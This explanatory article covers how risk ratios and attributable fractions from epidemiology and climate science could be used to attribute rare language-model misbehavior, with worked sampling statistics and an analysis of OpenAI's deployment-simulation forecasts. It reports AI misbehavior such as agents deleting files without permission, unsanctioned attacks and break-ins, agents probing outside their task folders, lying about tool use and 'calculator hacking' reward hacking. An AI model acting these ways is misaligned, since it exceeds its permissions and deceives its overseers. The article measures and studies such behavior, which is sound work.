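# Estimating the probabilities of rare language model outputs to attribute AI misbehavior

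## The risk ratio and the two probabilities it needs

A risk ratio measures how much a suspected cause raises the probability of an event. Epidemiologists compute it for diseases and climate scientists for heatwaves, and the same calculation could help to explain misbehavior by artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a company replaces its language model (a program that generates text in reply to text) with a newer one. The new model deletes a user's files without permission in 20 of every million conversations, up from 1 in every million with the old model. After a deletion, the user, the company or a court may ask how much the change of model is to blame.

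Two probabilities go into an answer. The factual probability, p1, is the probability of the misbehavior with the suspected cause present, here 20 in a million. The baseline probability, p0, is the probability of the same misbehavior with the suspected cause removed and all else held fixed, here 1 in a million. From these come two further quantities:

- risk ratio = p1/p0 = 20
- fraction of attributable risk = 1 − p0/p1 = 0.95

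The fraction of attributable risk is the share of the factual probability that the cause adds. Over ten million conversations, the new model would produce about 200 deletions and the old one about 10, so the extra 190 make up 95% of the new model's deletions.

The risk ratio is easy to compute once both probabilities are known, but they are hard to estimate. An investigator who ran both models on a few thousand conversations would probably see no deletion from either, and even far larger samples leave wide confidence intervals. Since 2024, researchers have built methods that estimate such small probabilities without waiting for the event to occur at its natural rate. Events this rare matter in practice because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties. A model that deletes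 someone's files in 20 of every million conversations would do so 2,000 times a day if it handled 100 million conversations daily.

### Origins in epidemiology and climate science

The best-known risk ratios concern smoking. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) recounts how Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that smokers had 9 to 30 times the usual risk of lung cancer. Governments acted on that evidence decades before biologists worked out how smoke causes cancer at the molecular level. Researchers can estimate a risk ratio without knowing the mechanism, which makes it attractive for studying language models, whose internal computations people understand poorly.

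Climate scientists borrowed the method at the start of this century. In *Liability for climate change*, Allen (2003) considered whether anyone could ever sue for damage to the climate. In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) applied the method to the summer of 2003, which had caused an estimated 20,000 excess deaths. They defined the event as a mean summer temperature more than 1.6°C above the 1961–90 average, a threshold that Europe had passed in no other year since records began in 1851. According to Carbon Brief, they then used a climate model to simulate the world as it was in 2003 and a world in which the industrial revolution never happened. They concluded with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk. The Encyclopédie de l'environnement gives their risk ratio as 4, with a range of 2 to 10, and the attributable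 fraction as 75%, with a range of 50% to 90%. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, gave the same formula for the attributable fraction, 1 − p0/p1.

### What the fraction means for one incident

p1 and p0 don't identify which of the 20 deletions would have happened anyway. Going from the group to a single case requires further assumptions. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) spells these out. It starts from the probability of necessary causation, which is the probability that the event would not have occurred without the cause, given that the cause was present and the event occurred. This probability equals the fraction of attributable risk if two conditions hold.

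One condition is exogeneity, which roughly means that nothing influences both the presence of the cause and the event. Climate modelers meet this condition because they set the greenhouse gases in each simulated world themselves. An experimenter who runs two language models on the same conversations meets it in the same way. Someone who compares logs of the two models in ordinary use may not meet it. If the new model attracted more programmers who gave it access to their files, part of the ratio of 20 would come from the difference in users.

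The other condition is monotonicity, which means that adding the cause never prevents the event. Hannart and colleagues consider exceptions physically unrealistic for most of the weather events they have in mind. Exceptions are easy to imagine for language models, since a new model may well handle correctly a conversation that went wrong with its predecessor. Without monotonicity, the fraction is only a lower bound on the probability of necessary causation. In the example, that probability is 0.95 if every conversation that goes wrong with the old model also goes wrong with the new one, and 1 if none does.

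Courts have used a risk ratio of 2 as a threshold for proving causation. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) explains that, under suitable assumptions, the probability of necessary causation reaches 50% exactly when the risk ratio reaches 2. For this reason, a federal court in California in 2004 required a "doubling of the risk" to prove that breast implants had caused a particular plaintiff's illness. A well-founded ratio of 20 would be far above this threshold.

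The risk ratio can be high even when the cause almost never produces the event. Hannart and colleagues define the probability of sufficient causation as the chance that adding the cause would have produced the event in a case where both were absent. Under the same two conditions, it equals 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0). For the file deletions, it is about 0.00002. For the 2003 heatwave, with illustrative values of 0.0008 for p0 and 0.008 for p1, they get a probability of 0.9 for necessary causation and 0.0072 for sufficient causation. They compare this to a case where someone fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hits a stranger a kilometer away. The shot was very unlikely to hit anyone, but legal blame depends on the fact that the stranger would have been unharmed without it.

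The numbers also depend heavily on how the event is defined. If the event is "at least one deletion in a million conversations" instead of "a deletion in this conversation", and conversations are independent, p1 rises to almost 1 and p0 to 0.63. Although neither model has changed, the risk ratio drops from 20 to 1.6, the attributable fraction drops from 0.95 to 0.37, and the probability of sufficient causation rises to nearly 1.

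### Choosing the baseline

"With the cause removed" is defined only once we specify what replaces the cause. For a language model, there are at least three natural choices. The figures below are invented and continue the example, with p1 fixed at 20 in a million.

| Baseline | p0, per million | Risk ratio | Attributable fraction | What a high ratio blames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predecessor model | 1 | 20 | 0.95 | The new release as a whole |
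| The same model before its last training stage | 16 | 1.25 | 0.20 | That training stage |
| The same model with one instruction or tool changed | 2 | 10 | 0.90 | The instruction or tool, and whoever chose it |

All three rows can be true at once. The fractions add up to more than 1 because a deletion may need both the new model and the careless instruction, so removing either one prevents it. Critics of weather attribution have objected that an event can't be attributed to one cause because every event has many. Hannart and colleagues reply that these critics define a cause far too strictly, as something both necessary and sufficient.

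The predecessor is the easiest baseline for a developer to set up. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, keeps the opening of a real conversation fixed and has a different model write the next response. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's earlier models and reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often in simulations. But two releases differ in training data, size, training methods and much else, and the ratio reflects the combined effect of all these differences. It also doesn't separate willingness from ability. A predecessor too weak to break into a server has a p0 near zero for break-ins, whatever its inclinations.

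Developers train models in stages, typically first on large amounts of text and later with rewards for good answers or completed tasks. A copy saved before one of these stages gives a more precise baseline, though usually only the developer has such copies. Even with full access, a developer may not find the cause of a behavior. After its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched its models and training data for the source of the biased reasoning involved and found no definitive root cause.

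Changing an instruction or a tool keeps the model the same and moves attention to the people who deployed it. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, measured how 12 features of a model's surroundings affect its rate of unsanctioned behavior. Six were strategic in nature and six were not, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the size of each effect. An outside investigator who wants to do this for a real incident has to know what the surroundings were. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what that takes: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools that the agent used. (An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a file system or a web browser.)

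### How a language model produces an output

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt is everything it receives before it answers, including any standing instructions and the earlier conversation. The model processes the prompt in successive layers, computing intermediate numbers called activations and finally a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The standard formula for converting logits into probabilities raises the constant e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 5, 3 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006.

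Greedy sampling always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Random sampling picks tokens according to their probabilities, so in the toy case it would pick the third token about once in 170 draws. Either way, the model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

Under random sampling, the probability of one exact answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which anyone with access to the logits can calculate. The probability of a kind of misbehavior is much harder to calculate, because a model can announce or carry out a deletion in a huge number of wordings. It also requires a grader, a fixed rule or a second model that labels each output as misbehavior or not. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, judge the last response in each conversation. p1 and p0 are therefore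 probabilities of an output that the grader flags, and their ratio makes sense only if both use the same grader.

### Rare prompts and rare samples

A misbehavior can be rare because few prompts trigger it or because it is unlikely on every prompt. A prompt's query-level probability is the chance that the model's sampled answer to it is a misbehavior. The overall probability is the average of these chances over a prompt distribution, the specified mix of inputs. One model might always delete files on 20 prompts in every million and never on the rest, while another might have a 20-in-a-million chance of deleting files on every prompt. Both models have the same overall probability, a p1 of 20 in a million.

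The model that fails on particular prompts and the model that fails at random need different investigations. For the first, running an ordinary prompt repeatedly reveals nothing, so investigators have to find the prompts that trigger the failure and learn how often users send them. For the second, they can use any prompt, but they have to catch an unlikely answer. Greedy sampling removes chance from the answer, so every query-level probability is 0 or 1, and a failure is rare only because the prompts that trigger it are rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses this setting to test estimators on eight kinds of random prompt, including English and Spanish text.

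Deliberate searches for bad behavior mostly find prompts with a high query-level probability. AISI notes the criticism that these findings leave it unclear how common the behavior is "in the wild".

An investigator often has the exact prompt that preceded the incident, and the risk ratio for that prompt can differ greatly from the ratio over all conversations. Suppose the new model deletes files in 50% of runs on the prompt and its predecessor does so in 40%. The risk ratio for the prompt is then 1.25, while the ratio over all conversations is still 20. The ratio over all conversations describes how the release affected users in general, while the ratio for the prompt takes into account more of what is known about this case. The attributable fraction for the prompt is only 0.2, but here that is a loose lower bound on the probability that the predecessor would not have deleted the files. If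 the two models' random draws are independent, that probability is 0.6.

### Risk ratios for AI incidents so far

Lists of AI incidents cannot supply either probability. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that raw counts depend on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often its use causes harm. A risk ratio uses only the last of these. Tempest-Walters proposes an "AI epidemiology" built on standardized records of AI advice to experts, but leaves population-level findings to future research.

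In the closest application, *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026), two public health researchers followed 200 agents built on nine models through the same 18 tasks each. They recorded when an agent opened files its task did not require, which they labeled curiosity, and when it went on to probe outside its task folder. Agents probed in 641 of 3,600 tasks (18%). The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high after curiosity earlier in the same task (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). If the link is causal, they estimate that preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of all probing.

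These figures differ from the ones defined above in three ways. An odds ratio and a risk ratio are nearly equal for rare events, but at a baseline risk of 15%, for instance, an odds ratio of 1.96 corresponds to a risk ratio of only 1.7. The quarter is a share of all probing, including probing by agents that had shown no curiosity, whereas the fraction of attributable risk covers only cases where the cause was present. Finally, nobody assigned curiosity to the agents, so exogeneity depends on statistical adjustment.

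Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, investigate single incidents in fleets of machines commanded by AI systems. Their software replays the recorded events without a suspect command and reports the command as a cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a set margin. A margin works here because the replay begins when the accident is already close. Over a whole prompt distribution, the difference between risks of 20 and 1 in a million would be smaller than any practical margin. If two commands were each enough to cause an injury, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a risk ratio of 1, as if it were harmless. Du and Chen instead assign each command a responsibility of one half.

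No one appears to have published a risk ratio for a single AI incident. The estimators come from efforts to judge risk before a model's release. Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model will misbehave in use, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* scores estimates by their value to auditors, who may miss real failures if an estimate is too low and waste effort if it is too high. Using the estimators for attribution is more demanding than forecasting because a risk ratio needs two probabilities for the same event instead of one, and an error in either affects the ratio.

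## How many samples direct counting takes

The simplest way to estimate p1 or p0 is direct sampling, which means running the model many times and counting how often the misbehavior occurs. When the misbehavior is rare, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of occurrences, and more runs help only by producing more of them.

### The error of a single rate

Suppose an investigator runs a model n times, each time on a freshly drawn prompt, and the misbehavior occurs k times. The estimated probability is k/n. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true probability p, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, √((1 − p)/(np)). For a tiny p, 1 − p is almost 1, so:

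relative standard error ≈ 1/√(np)

The expected number of events is np. Reducing the relative error to 10% therefore takes about 100 events, however rare they are. That means 10,000 runs at a probability of 1 in 100, and 100 million (10^8) runs at a baseline probability of 1 in a million. Halving the error to 5% at that baseline would take 400 million runs.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) does the same calculation for a language model that fails once in 100,000 attempts. Estimating that rate with a 10% error takes 10 million runs, which the paper calls infeasible on a limited budget. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock) applies the formula to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Measuring a rate that low to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires observing (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or driving about 8.8 billion miles. A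 fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 400 years to cover that distance. Thousands of copies of a language model can run at once, so the obstacle is usually money rather than time.

The formula assumes independent runs, and repeating a small set of prompts breaks that assumption. Suppose an investigator tests the model that always deletes files on 20 prompts in every million and never on the rest. Running 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each also gives a million runs, but there is only a 2% chance that the 1,000 prompts include a dangerous one. If they include one, it produces 1,000 deletions and an estimate 50 times too high.

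### The error of a ratio

Errors in a ratio are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale, where division becomes subtraction. The standard error of the natural logarithm of a rate is approximately the rate's relative standard error, here 1/√k. If the two samples are independent, the squared errors add up. With k1 events in the factual condition and k0 in the baseline condition:

standard error of ln(p1/p0) ≈ √(1/k1 + 1/k0)

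For a 95% confidence interval, the investigator divides the estimated ratio by e raised to 1.96 times this error to get the lower end, and multiplies by the same factor to get the upper end. Intervals computed at 95% confidence contain the true value in 95% of repetitions.

Suppose a million runs of each model give 20 deletions for the new model and 1 for the old one. The estimated ratio is 20, the standard error of its logarithm is √(1/20 + 1/1) ≈ 1.02, and the 95% interval runs from about 2.7 to 149. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the old model's single deletion. If the old model's true probability is 1 in a million, a million runs have a 37% chance of producing no deletions, a 37% chance of one and an 18% chance of two. With 20 deletions by the new model, the estimated ratio would then be infinite, 20 or 10.

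Estimating the ratio to within a factor of two, from 10 to 40, takes about 8.4 million runs per condition, which should produce 168 deletions from the new model and about 8 from the old one. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 444 million runs per condition. Running the old model more often than the new one reduces the total. With 9.8 million runs of the old model and 2.2 million of the new one, the investigator can reach a factor of two in 12 million runs instead of 16.8 million. Giving both models the same prompts helps less, since even if the old model's one deletion falls on a prompt where the new model also deletes files, the standard error only drops from 1.02 to 0.97.

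The attributable fraction, 1 − p0/p1, is less sensitive because it changes little once the ratio p1/p0 is large. An interval of 2.7 to 149 for the ratio corresponds to 0.63 to 0.99 for the fraction.

### Better intervals for small counts

The logarithmic interval relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful when one count is 1. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, compared it with several alternatives. Among the approximate methods, Koopman's score interval almost always did best. It tests every candidate value of the ratio against the observed counts with a chi-squared test and keeps the values that the test doesn't reject. For rare events and equal numbers of runs, a candidate ratio r stays in the 95% interval if

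(k1 − r·k0)² / (r·(k1 + k0)) ≤ 3.84

With counts of 20 and 1, this gives an interval of 3.4 to 117. Exact methods avoid the approximation by calculating the probabilities of the possible counts directly. One of them treats the total of 21 deletions as fixed and calculates how unevenly they could plausibly have split between the two models, which gives an interval of 3.2 to 829.

The three methods give very different upper limits but nearly the same lower limit, which matters more for blame. All three lower limits are above 2, the ratio that courts have used as a threshold. Fagerland and colleagues found that score intervals can be too narrow when the sample sizes differ and the proportions are small, as happens when an investigator gives the baseline more runs. *Confidence Intervals for a Ratio of Two Independent Binomial Proportions* (Price and Bonett, 2008) offers a Bayesian interval that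 is much easier to compute and performs about as well as the score method.

Climate scientists have often instead used the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed data. Paciorek, Stone and Wehner (2017), in *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather*, tested ten methods on simulated data, with 5,000 datasets for each of 100 combinations of sample size, probability and risk ratio, and found that the bootstrap performed poorly. It fails completely when the baseline count is zero, because every new sample also contains zero events. With one baseline deletion, 37% of the new samples would not include it and would give an infinite ratio. Paciorek et al. recommend Koopman's method or an exact method by Wang and Shan.

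### When the baseline count is zero

If the old model deletes nothing in a million runs, the estimated ratio is infinite, but the data still limit how large p0 can be. The probability of seeing no event in n runs is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. So p is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients and warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no events were detected.

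In the example, the rule puts p0 below 3 in a million. If p1 is 20 in a million, the risk ratio is at least 20/3 ≈ 6.7 and the attributable fraction is at least 0.85. These bounds ignore the error in p1. With both errors included, the exact method gives a lower limit of 6.2 for the risk ratio, and Koopman's method gives 7.4. The ratio has no upper limit because p0 could be arbitrarily close to zero.

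The 3 in the rule changes with the confidence level. Kim and colleagues observed zero failures in about a million runs and report a 99% interval from 0 to 5.3 in a million. Investigators can also use the rule to calculate how many runs without a failure they need to support a claim. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers.

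The 3/n limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want drug companies to use this limit when they assign a frequency to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale. As a result, some side effects that never occurred in trials look more common than they are. An investigator who used 3 in a million as the value of p0 would similarly overestimate p0 and make the ratio too small.

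Evidence can be strong even when the event never occurs in the baseline samples. Paciorek and colleagues studied the hot Texas summer of 2011 with 400 simulations that included human influence on the climate and 400 that did not. Temperatures reached the observed 2.62°C above average in 2 simulations with human influence and in none without, and the lower confidence limit for the ratio of the two probabilities was only 0.74. When they lowered the threshold to 2.0°C, the counts were 43 and 0, and the lower limit rose to 16. At 0.43°C, the counts were 357 and 90, for a ratio of 4.0 and a 90% interval of 3.4 to 4.6. Defining the event more broadly makes the estimate more precise but changes the question it answers. An investigator of AI misbehavior could similarly count all unauthorized changes to files instead of only deletions.

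Showing that the new model at least doubled the risk takes far fewer runs than measuring the ratio to within a factor of two. With equal numbers of runs, the exact method gives 95% confidence that the ratio exceeds 2 if the new model makes 8 deletions and the old model none, or 12 and 1. If the true probabilities are 20 and 1 in a million, a million runs per model would be enough to show this more than 90% of the time.

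All this assumes that the investigator knows what to count. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a kind of misbehavior that nobody had defined in advance only if it appeared at least 10 times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out only new kinds with a rate above 2.9 in 100,000. The rule of three would have given a limit of 0.4 in 100,000.

### Smoothing

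Analysts often add a fraction of an event to each count so that a count of zero doesn't produce an infinite ratio. Williams and colleagues estimate a rate as (K + 1/2)/(N + 1), where K is the number of events in N samples. This estimate, called Jeffreys smoothing, is the posterior mean under a standard Bayesian prior. They prefer it to the older Laplace smoothing, (K + 1)/(N + 2), because it adds half as many imaginary observations.

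With large counts the choice makes no difference, but with counts near zero it largely determines the ratio, as these examples with equal numbers of runs show:

| Deletions, new model / old model | Ratio without smoothing | Jeffreys | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 0 | infinite | 41 | 21 |
| 20 / 1 | 20 | 13.7 | 10.5 |
| 168 / 8 | 21 | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| 2,000 / 100 | 20 | 19.9 | 19.8 |

The ratio in the first row doubles or halves depending on the convention used. Intervals built on smoothed counts can also mislead. For counts of 20 deletions and 0, adding half an event to each and using the logarithmic method gives an interval of 2.5 to 678, but the data don't rule out a ratio of 10,000.

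If both counts are zero, the smoothed ratio depends only on the sample sizes. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with GPT-5.2. For a misbehavior that never appeared in either set, Jeffreys smoothing would give a ratio of 0.29, making the newer model look more than three times safer. In one of their comparisons, three earlier models had produced no extremist content on a set of difficult prompts. A forecast fitted to those smoothed zeros was 0.1 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 4.6.

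Smoothing is useful for keeping a calculation finite across many categories, but the raw counts and a lower limit are more informative for attributing a single incident. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists another option for zero counts, which is to report only the difference between the two risks. In the example, that difference would be about 20 extra deletions per million conversations.

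### Where counting is enough

Counting works well for misbehavior that occurs at least once in a few thousand runs. Kim and colleagues cite a violation rate of 0.0559% for an OpenAI model on the company's internal safety tests. Measuring such a rate to within 10% would take about 180,000 runs. Kim and colleagues also estimated how often small models get variants of a school math problem wrong when each trial takes the majority answer of 16 attempts. The rates were 0.0614% for one model and 0.0254% for another. A million trials per model would estimate the ratio of these two rates at 2.4, with an interval of about 2.1 to 2.8.

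Counting is practical for rarer outputs when each run is cheaper. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the tokens that eight models used as coding agents on 500 real software problems. An average task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem, mainly because the agent feeds its growing record of the task back into the model at every step.

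The table below shows the cost of measuring a risk ratio of 20 to within a factor of two, using the same number of runs for each model. It assumes that each agent run costs $1 and each chat costs 1/1,200 of that.

| Baseline probability | Runs, both models together | Cost with chats | Cost with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 16,800 | $14 | $16,800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.68 million | $1,400 | $1.68 million |
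| 1 in a million | 16.8 million | $14,000 | $16.8 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.68 billion | $1.4 million | $1.68 billion |

A developer, or an outside researcher with a modest grant, can afford to count events as rare as 1 in a million in short chats. With agents, the same $14,000 buys 14,000 runs, which is enough to estimate only baseline probabilities above roughly 1 in 800. Deleting files, attacking servers and most other actions that cause damage outside a conversation require an agent, so the most serious incidents are also the expensive ones to count. The cost of agent runs is also hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and that models asked to predict their own token use underestimated it.

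## Replaying real conversations and incidents with a different model

The most realistic prompts for counting misbehavior come from people's real conversations. Williams and colleagues reuse these conversations in a procedure that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. They developed it for forecasting, but investigators can also use it to estimate p1 and p0 on identical prompts.

### How deployment simulation works

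The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model. Keep each conversation up to and including the drawn message, and delete everything after it. The remaining part is the prefix.
2. Generate. Give each prefix to the new model, under conditions as close to real use as possible, and record its next reply.
3. Audit. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
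4. Estimate. Write a grader for each kind of misbehavior, freeze it, and count the replies it flags. Their share of all replies is the forecast.
5. Check. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y when model X answers prefixes from conversations with model Y. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is therefore the rate for 5.4 → 5.2, in which GPT-5.4 answers prefixes that came from its predecessor, GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 also answers those prefixes afresh, the two rates give a risk ratio:

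risk ratio = rate(5.4 → 5.2) / rate(5.2 → 5.2)

Both models are given the same prompts and graders, so the exogeneity condition holds. After an incident with the new model, an investigator would more naturally start from the new model's conversations and compare 5.4 → 5.4 with 5.2 → 5.4. The ratio between them would cover what people asked the new model, including requests they might never have made to the old one.

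The replay covers only one reply, and the earlier replies came from a different model, so it may miss problems that the new model would create gradually over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the rates describe ordinary chat.

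The graders looked for 11 kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine kinds of misaligned conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool. In real use, GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, depending on the kind. The lowest rate is about 20 times a baseline of 1 in a million.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecasts with outcomes for 20 categories in each of three releases, giving 60 pairs. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

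The correlation mostly shows that the method can distinguish common misbehaviors from rare ones. A risk ratio compares two models' rates of the same misbehavior, which requires a finer distinction. For nine kinds of harmful content, the researchers list how the real rate changed at each of the three releases. In 14 of those 27 cases, the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so the typical forecast error was as large as the change itself.

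Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses. The first was that deployment simulation would give better forecasts than assuming that every category's rate stays the same as under GPT-5.2, a risk ratio of 1. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. For a forecast p and K flagged replies out of N, the score is −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)], and lower is better.

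Deployment simulation scored better than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. The registered test gave a p-value of 0.66, so it does not support the claim that replay forecasts rates better. An earlier version of the analysis gave a p-value of 0.20, but it contained a transcription error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268.

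A few common misbehaviors dominate the average. For fabricated facts, replay predicted a rate of 127 per 100,000, while the old rate was 268 and the new rate was 322, so assuming no change was much more accurate. For lying about tools, replay predicted 198, while the old rate was 65 and the new rate was 207, so replay was much more accurate. Replay would have been more accurate on average if fabricated facts were excluded, and the old rates would have been far more accurate if lying about tools were excluded.

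Replay did better where rates changed a lot. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most for attribution, but nobody knows in advance which categories will have them.

To test the second hypothesis, the researchers compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused misbehavior before. Replay forecast the rate of misbehavior better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. Replay also correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases with a large change, compared with 7 for the existing tests.

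The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehavior would occur above the audit's detection threshold of about 0.003%, and the audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found none. For known kinds of misbehavior, OpenAI estimates that the method works for rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages. In the file-deletion example, p1 is four times this limit and p0 is a fifth of it, so a replay of 200,000 conversations would produce about four deletions by the new model and most likely none by the old one.

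### Calculator hacking

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning a good score in training in a way the developers did not intend. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit would have caught it before that model's release. It was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the period, so this result is weak evidence of how many others the audit would catch.

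The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate in real use had been 11.0. Dividing the forecast by that rate gives a ratio of 0.15, which would suggest that the new model had cut calculator hacking by about 85%. Using the actual rate instead gives a ratio of 3.2 and an attributable fraction of 0.69. In the file-deletion example, underestimating p1 by the same factor would turn a risk ratio of 20 into 0.95, wrongly suggesting that the new model did not increase the risk.

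A larger sample would not have helped. If the forecast used all 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, it corresponds to about three flagged replies, which is compatible with a true rate of at most 4.4 per 100,000. In production, the rates imply about 22 cases for GPT-5.2 and 246 for GPT-5.4, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.1 to 5 for the ratio. A confidence interval around the forecast ratio would have been narrow enough to look convincing but would have missed the true value.

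### Separating environment error from prompt error

A forecast can fail because the replay differs technically from real use (environment error) or because people send the new model different conversations (prompt error). To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations after its release. The total error is then a product of two factors:

forecast / actual rate = [rate(5.4 → 5.2) / rate(5.4 → 5.4)] × [rate(5.4 → 5.4) / actual rate]

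The first factor measures prompt error, because only the prefixes differ. The second measures environment error, because the model is the same and the prefixes come from the same period. The two errors can partly cancel, for example when the replay makes a behavior too rare and the old prompts make it too common.

Environment error caused most of the largest failures. With a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment alone must therefore have made calculator hacking at least eight times too rare. The researchers suspect this happened mainly because they used different software from the system that serves real users, a problem they have since fixed.

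Environment error distorts a risk ratio less if it affects both models equally. When GPT-5.2 answered prompts in the replay, graders flagged harassment 37.6 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 56.0 in real use. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 36.5 in the replay and 63.4 in real use. Both replay rates are far too low, but the ratio of GPT-5.4's rate to GPT-5.2's is 0.97 in the replay, close to the 1.13 from real use. An investigator can't assume that the error always affects both models equally, because if one model relies more on a tool that the replay handles badly, its rate will fall more than the other's.

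Prompt error affects the ratio differently. Both models answer the same prefixes, so a change in users can't be mistaken for a difference between the models. But the ratio describes only the sampled conversations, and what users talk about changes quickly. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may have contributed.

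### Risk ratios for successive models

Williams and colleagues list rates from both real use and replay for the nine kinds of harmful content. Each older model's replay rates appear to come from its own conversations, the same ones the newer model answered. If so, each pair of replay rates gives a risk ratio on shared prompts. The table shows four of the 27 pairs, with rates per 100,000 replies.

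| Misbehavior and models | Real use, old / new | Ratio in real use | Replay, old / new | Ratio in replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 11.4 / 38.0 | 3.3 | 12.2 / 20.2 | 1.7 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 53.0 / 88.7 | 1.7 | 56.2 / 37.8 | 0.67 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 24.9 / 15.9 | 0.64 | 26.2 / 15.9 | 0.61 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 56.0 / 63.4 | 1.1 | 37.6 / 36.5 | 0.97 |

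Hateful content became 3.3 times as common after GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.1 to 5.3. An investigator with only the logs would attribute 70% of GPT-5.1's cases to the new model. But when both models answered the same prompts, hateful content was only 1.7 times as common with GPT-5.1, and the share of cases attributable to the new model was 40%.

When GPT-5.1 answered prefixes from its own conversations, its rate was 37.9, almost exactly the real rate of 38.0, so environment error doesn't explain the gap. The rise from 11.4 to 38.0 therefore splits into a factor of about 1.7 for the change of model on fixed prompts, a factor of about 1.9 for the change in prompts, and a small correction for the replay.

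Users may not account for all of that 1.9. A prefix contains the model's earlier replies as well as the user's messages. If GPT-5.1 let conversations drift towards hateful content over several turns, its influence would be part of the prefix, and an investigator using the replay would count it as a change in prompts. To separate the model's influence from the users', the investigator would have to replay whole conversations from the first message, with simulated users who react to what each model writes.

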